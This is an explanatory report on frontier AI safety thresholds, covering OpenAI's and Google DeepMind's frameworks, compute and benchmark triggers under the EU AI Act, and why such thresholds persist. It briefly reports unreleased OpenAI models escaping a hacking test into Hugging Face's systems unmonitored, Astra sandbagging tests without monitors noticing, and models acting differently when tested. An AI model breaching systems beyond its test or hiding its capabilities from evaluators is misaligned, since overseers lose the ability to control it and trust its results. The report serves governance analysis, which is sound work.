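The first models OpenAI released under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and it found both below High in every category. Three months later, in July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic had made the same kind of decision about Opus 4 in May.

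According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has done this whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Some of OpenAI's tests, like Anthropic's, can rule out a capability but cannot confirm it. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a high risk.

Even when a developer rates a model cautiously, people can dispute which safeguards the rating requires. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts accused the company of omitting the required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts harmfully. OpenAI answered that these safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, according to Fortune's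 *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026).

Both sides can cite the text of version 2. It requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity, without further conditions, but the description of the risk next to this requirement mentions long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, which the company had classed as research only and for which it had set no threshold.

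The question became more pressing in July, after unreleased OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

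### The first Critical model

The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that Version 2 did not specify safeguards for Critical models. Instead, OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its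 largest planned run. It had also extended its monitoring, which used computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

This was only a partial halt, since some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new rules. Those rules were arguably the missing Critical standard, which would mean that work meeting them was allowed, but also that OpenAI wrote the standard after it had built the model, under pressure to continue. The break-in at Hugging Face and the findings about Astra came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the threshold. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in.

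On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met its Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials run by experts, it found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks. These trials match the wording of the threshold much more closely than ExploitBench does.

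OpenAI released Astra two days later and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It had judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as version 2 requires. Under the 2023 framework, the safeguards would have had to bring the rating down from critical to medium when the capability tests were repeated on the safeguarded model. OpenAI dropped that method in version 2 because it considered it flawed. The method could probably mislead, since a model that refuses every question scores low even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals. But the new test has no fixed level that an outsider could check.

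In published results, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol, leaving other safeguards to stop the rest. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra, when told to do so, could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. Low scores are weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold if the model can hide what it is able to do.

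OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version by early December. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

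Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model at one of these levels may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an early critique, counted seven levels in the 2024 version, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The first autonomy level was a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware.

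Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", which a model would pass some way before it reached a critical level. In the 2024 version of its framework, the company aimed to run them after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. If a model passed, the company would write a response plan based on the level, the results and how it meant to use the model. OpenAI's framework had set a consequence for each rating in advance, whereas Google DeepMind left much of its response undecided until it had a result. This made Google DeepMind's framework harder to violate, but it also gave outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

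Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework covered more kinds of risk. In February 2025, version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developer's (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 added a critical level for harmful manipulation that September, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The new level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Version 3.0 also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such a model could do harm inside the company before any release.

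In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework introduced "tracked capability levels", meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI had removed its lower levels a year earlier because it did not use them. A lower level is useful only if the company acts when a model reaches it, but it can provide some of the warning that would otherwise have to come from well-timed tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new levels and a higher security standard, but found the new section on governance thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgment. Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July 2026.

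### Testing after a twofold or sixfold rise

The time between two tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × log(interval) ÷ log(growth per year)

At recent growth rates of 11- to 14-fold a year, effective compute doubles in a little over three months and rises sixfold in eight to nine months. During a thousandfold rise, OpenAI would have tested about ten times and Google DeepMind about four. But for a model in continuous fine-tuning, Google DeepMind's three-month rule would usually have required a test before compute rose sixfold.

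The longer a company waits between tests, the earlier its warning must come. Suppose it has a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's and a model falls just short of the warning level. If the company tests after every sixfold rise, the model would reach the dangerous level as the next test began. If it tests after every twofold rise, the model would still be a factor of three below that level at the next test. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between tests, but a buffer is useful only if the company can tell how far a model is from the threshold, and Anthropic dropped its own buffer because it could not.

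To justify either interval, a company would have needed measurements of how much dangerous capabilities change when effective compute rises by a given factor. OpenAI explained the reasoning behind each of its risk levels but gave none for the factor of two. The sixfold interval had a clear purpose, but no known measurement showed that six was safe and eight was not. Within eight months the three companies had chosen intervals of two, four and six for much the same task. They may have weighed the burden of testing differently, but the spread suggests that they relied on judgment rather than shared evidence.

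Effective compute is also a flawed trigger for testing, because a developer knows how much training compute it has used but learns how much a new method improves a model only by measuring the result. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was much stronger than V3 but had taken only about a fifth more training compute. A developer counting only operations would not have reached even the twofold interval. One that counted the improvement in effective compute would have had to test the model before it knew that testing was required. OpenAI's provision for algorithmic breakthroughs covered such cases in principle, if someone recognised the breakthrough.

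OpenAI dropped the twofold rule in April 2025 without mentioning it in the change log. Version 2 instead applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI notes in the same document that advances in reasoning had made it possible to improve models with less training, which is a good reason to stop relying on compute. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models. It is less clear whether Google DeepMind still uses the sixfold rule. Flynn and colleagues still describe early-warning evaluations as the core of Google DeepMind's process, but their summary of versions 3.0 and 3.1 gives no compute interval.

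Tests tied to releases avoid the problem of measuring effective compute, but they can come too late for a model that is dangerous during development. Version 2 allows OpenAI to test a model partway through training if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, so the timing of these tests depends on the forecasts. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in happened during a test.

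## Benchmark scores as proposed legal criteria

Developers can replace their own tests when the results stop being useful, but a law that named a particular test and a pass mark would be much harder to correct. No American or European law on powerful models sets such a test yet. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it makes benchmarks part of the legal definition of a systemic-risk model, but it does not specify which benchmarks or what scores.

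### Benchmarks in the AI Act

The 10^25 FLOP presumption is formally a shortcut for the test in Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, under which regulators assess high-impact capabilities with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". A model trained with far less compute could in principle meet that test on its benchmark results alone, but its developer cannot know which results would be enough.

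Benchmarks also matter when the Commission designates a model by decision. Annex XIII lists seven criteria, including the model's size, its training data and its number of users. Point (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, along with the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, and its only numerical threshold is 10,000 registered business users in the EU, at which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market. An official who treats a benchmark as one piece of evidence among several can disregard a score that looks wrong, so a poor benchmark does less harm here than in an automatic trigger.

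According to *Recital 111* of the act, reproduced by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties of their own, but meeting this standard would require the kind of validation that the compute threshold never had. A benchmark that predicted general ability well would meet only part of the standard, because it should also predict systemic risk.

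In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. One was the compute study that recommended 10^26 FLOP, and two others proposed ways to use benchmarks.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest the following procedure:

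1. The regulator, perhaps with a group of experts, picks benchmarks that are widely accepted, varied, public, cheap to run and not saturated.
2. It collects the scores of many models on all of them.
3. It puts the scores on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. This sum is the general capability score.
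4. It chooses a reference model on the border of the "most advanced" group. That model's score becomes the threshold.
5. Developers test new models in stages. A model that gets less than 65% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, needs no further testing. The next stage uses science and mathematics questions, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests and receive a combined score.
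6. The regulator updates the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the scoring on 33 models and four benchmarks. Besides MMLU-Pro, they used GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was:

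capability score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, chosen only as an illustration. Its four results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a threshold of about 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding. The table compares this threshold with the legal one for three models whose developers published enough information to calculate their training compute.

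| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Capability score | Above GPT-4o's 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | about 8 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |

The two rules classify each of the three models differently. The benchmark score works better here for finding the most capable models, because it identifies two efficient models that the compute threshold misses.

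The ranking also depended little on the choice of benchmarks. When Hobbhahn and colleagues left out any one of the four, the order of only about 4% of model pairs reversed. But these checks compare capability scores with other capability scores, and the study does not establish whether the method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

A faulty test run distorted the results far more than the choice of benchmarks did. DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, ranked 31st out of 33 because it repeatedly ran out of space before giving an answer. It scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the staged procedure would have excused it from all further testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this failure and warn that there may be others. Another likely error is the 73.3% score on the hardest mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023, just ahead of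 OpenAI's o1-preview. That score must come from a bad run or from the researchers' method of filling in missing results.

The reference model also went out of date quickly. The proposers used GPT-4o as their example for February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the threshold were the score of o1-preview, the closest model to o1 in the data, only two would meet it.

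### Adding tests for harmful behaviour

A capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and a weaker one can be. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or behaves in harmful ways. The testing has two stages:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability tests, plus quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, for example in conversations with simulated users. A model that scores low and raises no warning signs is normally exempt from more testing.
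2. Models above the capability threshold, and any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, take detailed tests for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Vanschoren also wants human experts to attack the models, because fixed questions miss dangers that nobody foresaw. An expert group would set the thresholds and probably update the tests every six months.

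The proposal doesn't specify whether a model must be both highly capable and prone to harm, or only one of these. If both are required, a very capable model that behaves well in tests would escape the extra duties, even though high-impact capabilities are sufficient under the act. If either is enough, the safety tests could bring in weaker models. This second version is more useful but fits the act badly, because the Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Point (e) of Annex XIII also refers to evaluations of capability, not of harmful tendencies.

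The tests are also at an early stage. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature and the tests for manipulation and loss of control much less so. A survey cited in the study found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a single narrow subject, and many include questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. The main example for loss of control is METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete with 50% reliability. It measures ability, and a model may be able to work alone for a day without having any tendency to escape control.

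### What validation would require

To meet the standard in Recital 111, a benchmark would have to measure the ability it is meant to measure, predict harm outside the test, and give stable results when testers change the prompts, the tools or the amount of computation the model uses.

Many benchmarks do not clearly measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many of the benchmarks targeted abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no settled definition, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies, published over the previous ten years, on problems with benchmarking. They found biased datasets, poor documentation,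 test answers that had leaked into training data, and a failure to separate real differences from noise. Three of these researchers also edited the two Joint Research Centre studies, which cite the review.

Some safety benchmarks also largely follow general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) used principal component analysis to give dozens of models a general capability score, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues did later, and then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Several tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which Vanschoren lists as relevant to manipulation. Some tests of social bias did not. A second trigger made up of closely correlated tests would mostly select the same models as the first. The correlation is not always a fault, since a more capable model may in fact know more about making a pathogen.

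Predicting harm is harder, because researchers need to know what models with different scores did outside the test. For hacking, they could compare scores with how often models break into well-defended systems whose owners have agreed to the attempt. They can't do the same for biological weapons, so trials like Anthropic's, in which volunteers planned an attack with and without a model, are probably as close as they can get.

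A legislator would also need to know how often the test is wrong. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 10 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones, it would flag 8 dangerous and 10 harmless models. Most of the models facing extra duties would then be harmless, and the test would miss two dangerous ones. Legislators need the real figures to choose a sensible pass mark, and neither Joint Research Centre study reports them.

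Stability is the easiest requirement to check, and benchmark scores do poorly on it. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% …* (2026) reports that the organisers of a puzzle benchmark got 62.7% for one model with their standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system. With a legal threshold of 80%, the choice of software would have decided whether the law covered the model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives an older example. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas Epoch AI measured 11% with its own tools.

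Hobbhahn and colleagues would prescribe the prompts, settings and number of runs, which would make results comparable. But they acknowledge that their procedure is not designed to get the best performance from a model. Someone planning an attack would try to get the best performance.

Relying on even a carefully standardised test means assuming that a model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, because test questions and invented scenarios often differ from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back will look less capable. A high score on new, difficult questions is still good evidence of ability, since a model cannot solve a problem by pretending. But a developer trying to show that the law does not apply would submit a low capability score or a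 clean safety result, which is much weaker evidence.

### A 50% threshold on FrontierMath

The record of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems written by experts for Epoch AI, shows how fast a reasonable-looking threshold can become useless. Nobody has proposed the benchmark as a legal criterion, and skill at mathematics is not dangerous in itself.

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath Tier 4 test in July 2025. Suppose a legislature had then imposed duties on any model that solved more than half of the problems. The best model at the time solved about 5%, so the 50% threshold would have seemed distant. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*, an entry in an online encyclopedia,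 gives 48% for a Google system that coordinated several AI agents. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

| Date | System | Version of the test | Score | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Original | about 5% | No |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | No |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | No |
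| First half of 2026 | Google's system of agents | Original | 48% | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | Yes |

The threshold would have covered none of these systems in 2025. In 2026 it would have covered Astra, but by then the test could no longer be used to distinguish Astra from a stronger system. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported on 12 September that AI had solved every problem in the set at least once and that Epoch AI had declared the test saturated. A regulator who reviewed the threshold every six months could have seen it go from too high to matter to too low to be informative between two consecutive reviews.

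The test also changed in the meantime. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives a final figure of 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The original scores covered 48 problems, so 41 should remain, and Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41.

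The mathematicians' corrections could have changed which models the law covered. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 problems. If none of those 18 was among the seven removed, the model would have needed to solve only three of the 12 corrected problems to reach 21 out of 41, or 51%, and cross the legal threshold.

Small tests are also imprecise. If one treats the 48 problems as a random sample of their kind, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% has a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 52%, which includes the threshold. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. A regulator would need about 380 questions to measure a score near 50% to within five points. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using only 50 tasks from one programming benchmark, which would give that part of the score a margin of error of about 14 points.

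The definition of saturation also works badly on small tests. A benchmark counts as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. Tier 4 has 41 problems, each worth 2.4 points, so it would qualify only after all three models had solved every problem.

A regulator would also have to consider who paid for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems, with their solutions. This access does not appear to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55% of the problems Epoch AI had withheld and 25% of those OpenAI could access. Still, a competitor could reasonably object to a legal test if another company had seen some of the answers.

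### The case for using benchmarks

Despite these problems, a benchmark score has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects what the finished model can do, however the developer achieved it. A regulator can therefore use it to identify small, capable models such as DeepSeek-V3, and to stop treating an old, inefficient model as dangerous just because it took a lot of compute to train. Most question-and-answer benchmarks are also cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest rejecting any that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days.

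Some companies agree in part. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls capability evaluations the best measure. But it argues that benchmarks are saturated and replaced too quickly to give companies legal certainty on their own, and proposes them as an optional alternative to the compute threshold.

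If "optional" meant that developers could choose which rule applied to them, Meta could choose the benchmark for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek could choose compute for V3, and neither model would be covered at the GPT-4o threshold. If crossing either threshold were enough, both models would be covered. That rule would produce more false alarms, but it would prevent developers from picking the measure that suits their model.

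A combined score also hides differences between abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general capability index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software engineering part. A general threshold of 165 would have covered Astra but not Fable 5.1, which is a poor result if the main concern is hacking. Separate thresholds for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but each would need its own validation.

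Benchmarks need a finished model, so duties that begin during training would still depend on compute, the first filter in Heim and Koessler's scheme.

### Replacing the questions regularly

Several of the objections concern fixed questions, which leak into training data, reward developers who train for them and become too easy. A regulator could avoid much of this by using new questions each time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, already does this. For its third batch, in October 2026, it gave five AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours, and 30 experts met for two days to grade the answers. Astra solved seven, and a system that an academic team built on Astra solved nine. The next batch is due in January 2027.

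New questions create a problem of comparison, since a higher score may just mean an easier batch. One way to handle this is to adapt the reference model proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues:

1. Experts write a new set of questions and keep it secret.
2. The regulator runs the new model and an unchanged reference model on the set, with the same tools and budget.
3. The law applies if the new model does at least as well as the reference model.
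4. The regulator publishes the questions afterwards so that outsiders can look for errors, and never uses them again.

The legal threshold would then be a level of ability instead of a percentage, and an easier batch of questions would raise both models' scores. The reference model would have to stay available for years, and the questions could not be too easy or too hard for it. Ten questions would be far too few, because one lucky answer would change the score by ten percentage points.

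A test made of open problems avoids leaked answers altogether. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and had a computer check any proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none. A full run could cost $20,400, about twenty times the limit Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. Also, few dangerous abilities can be tested this way, because a computer can confirm a mathematical proof or a working software attack but not a plan for a biological weapon.

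Secret questions also reduce the legal certainty that makes thresholds attractive. Hobbhahn and colleagues want developers to be able to test their own models, which requires public questions, but they also suggest hidden ones to detect cheating. A regulator could publish practice questions of similar difficulty and run the official test itself. Developers could then roughly estimate their models' scores, though those close to the threshold would have to wait for the official result. Hidden questions do not stop models from recognising that they are being tested, and new questions do not show that a score predicts harm. To show that, someone would have to track the tested models after release and compare their behaviour with their scores.

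## Why outdated thresholds are kept or changed

Some AI thresholds changed within months of adoption, while others stayed in force long after advances in the technology had made them outdated. For the company policies in the table, "first change" means the first major revision.

| Rule | Measure | Evidence at adoption | Who can change it | Time to first change | Direction | Who pressed for change |
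|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US computer exports (1997 act) | Speed: 2,000 MTOPS | None on danger at that speed | President, after a report to Congress and a 180-day wait | 2 years | Looser | Computer makers |
| US AI chip exports (2022) | Processing and link speed | Fitted to the leading chip | Commerce Department | 1 year | Tighter; looser in 2026 | Officials, after Nvidia redesigned its chips |
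| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 operations | Scaling laws; no model that large | Commerce Department | None before revocation | – | Some researchers and think tanks |
| EU systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP | Fitted to GPT-4 and Gemini | Commission, by delegated act | None so far | – | France, Germany, outside experts, trade groups (all for a higher figure) |
| EU general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Rough estimate for a billion-parameter model | Commission | 3 months, from draft to final text | Looser | Software companies criticised the draft |
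| EU benchmark criteria | No test or score chosen | Too weak, in the AI Office's view | Commission | – | – | Some companies, as an alternative to compute |
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Compute figure copied | Legislature | None so far | – | Few on the figure itself |
| New York RAISE Act | Now the same as California's | Compute figure copied | Legislature | A few months | Looser | Lawmakers aligning it with California |
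| Anthropic's policy | Capability thresholds | Company judgment | Company | 13 months | Mostly looser | The company |
| OpenAI's framework | Risk levels | Estimates it called speculative | Company | 16 months | Mixed | The company |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical capability levels | Company judgment | Company | 9 months | Wider | The company |

Most of these changes had little to do with evidence about risk. None of the rules began with a demonstration that danger starts near the threshold, and California's legislators deleted the only reason they had written down for theirs. An early version of SB 53 contained a finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier of foundation model development" and covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The amendments printed in the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection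 keep the 10^26 figure but remove the finding and add a revenue condition, which may have made the finding seem redundant.

The EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable criteria for classifying general-purpose models, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. It used compute instead, although nobody had validated compute as a measure of risk either.

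Whether a threshold changes depends partly on who has the power to change it. The Commission could raise the general-purpose figure in its guidelines without anyone's consent. The final version also requires the developer of a distilled model to count the compute that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). New York's legislature needed one law to cover distilled models and another to remove them. But the Commission has not used its power to change the 10^25 threshold, and New York passed its second law within months.

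### What the theories predict

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A small group with a lot at stake will organise more readily than a large group whose members each lose a little. One of his tests used a numerical threshold, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks. They were also higher where the roads were better, so engineering mattered as well as interests.

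An example with invented figures shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose that an outdated threshold costs each of 30 developers €1 million a year in unnecessary assessments, and that raising it would add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident costing €100 billion. Raising the threshold would save the developers €30 million a year and cost the public an expected €100 million. But the public's cost is only about 22 cents a year for each of the EU's 450 million residents, so only the developers would hire lobbyists.

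On Stigler's account, a firm just above a threshold will want it raised, and a firm just below will oppose lowering it. A firm far above it gains little from a modest increase and may prefer a threshold that also covers its smaller rivals.

The political scientist Paul Pierson explains why rules persist even when nobody powerful benefits from them. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), he draws on the economist W. Brian Arthur for four reasons why an arrangement becomes harder to leave over time:

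- people have already paid the cost of setting it up;
- they have learned to work with it;
- they gain from doing the same as everyone else;
- they make plans on the assumption that it will last.

Pierson thinks these effects are especially strong in politics, where there is little competition to drive out bad rules and lawmakers often deliberately make rules hard to change. A threshold is therefore likely to become harder to change as it ages and more governments copy it. Replacing the measure is probably harder than changing the value, because people have built their procedures around the measure.

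The history of the thresholds supports some of this. US officials repeatedly raised the export limits on computers but took more than ten years to replace the MTOPS metric. The one amendment to New York's law brought its wording closer to California's. However, the export limits did not become harder to raise as they aged, and Congress even shortened the waiting period for raising them.

A developer that has set up a team to assess its models has little reason to oppose raising a compute threshold, because the team would have fewer models to assess. It has more reason to oppose replacing that threshold with one based on benchmarks, which would require new tests and staff.

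Grandfathering, the practice of exempting existing products from new rules, can be another source of resistance. The economist Robert Stavins's *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) examines laws that set stricter pollution standards for new plants than for old ones. Such laws give owners a reason to keep old plants running, and established companies may support strict standards that apply mainly to newcomers. Companies with exempt products would probably defend the exemption.

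Exemptions for existing models probably have little effect on whether compute thresholds are kept or changed. An exempt coal plant can run for 50 years, but developers usually replace a language model within a year or two, so its exemption soon loses its value. Exemptions may matter more for the EU's high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, which a company can sell for years without a significant change in design.

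These accounts mostly leave out the officials who make the decision. Kent Weaver, another political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. An official who raises a threshold shortly before an accident is easy to blame. If the official leaves an outdated threshold alone, many companies and a few overworked regulators share the burden, and hardly anyone else notices. If Weaver is right, officials will tend to be slow to loosen a rule and quick to tighten it after something goes wrong.

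Congress tightened export controls on computers after Russian weapons laboratories obtained American machines, but officials loosened them several times from 1999 to 2002. The officials had a good defence against blame because foreign buyers could get similar computers anyway. The European Commission cannot use that defence if it loosens a testing rule such as the AI Act's.

### CCIA and the EU threshold

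While negotiators were still writing the AI Act, Google (2023) warned in a position paper against hasty changes to the text "without proper assessment, evidence, and discussion". It wanted the act to regulate general-purpose models only in high-risk uses. Within weeks, the negotiators agreed on a training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

When the Commission published its omnibus bill on 19 November 2025, CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) criticised the bill for missing a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". The statement did not propose a new figure or discuss which models were dangerous. Google belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), as do Amazon, Apple and Uber, according to Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

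Other companies had been more specific. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the submission in the German lobbying register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. It argued that the 10^25 threshold covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It also objected to a proposal to add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original, because a small company could then cross the threshold by making minor changes to a model just below it. Such a company might avoid even safety improvements to stay under the threshold.

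Stigler's theory explains these positions fairly well. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would take some of the larger companies' older and medium-sized models out of scope, such as Google's first Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. However, leading developers would still have to assess their best models, so they would benefit only modestly.

That may be why CCIA did not press the point for long. Two months later, none of the eight recommendations in CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concerned the compute threshold. One possible reason is that the Commission could change the threshold without the bill. Another is that only a few of CCIA's members train such large models, whereas many sell or use systems affected by the rest of the act.

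The first recommendation was to set fixed dates in the high-risk rules, which Parliament and the Council later did. The Commission had planned to link the duties to the arrival of standards, which might have given companies only six or twelve months to comply. CCIA called this mechanism "complex and arbitrary".

CCIA's requests fit the grandfathering theory less well. It wanted the later dates to protect systems already on the market, as the theory predicts. But for the separate duty to label AI-generated content, it wanted a 12-month grace period for new systems as well as existing ones. Companies that expect to keep launching products gain little from an advantage limited to their existing ones.

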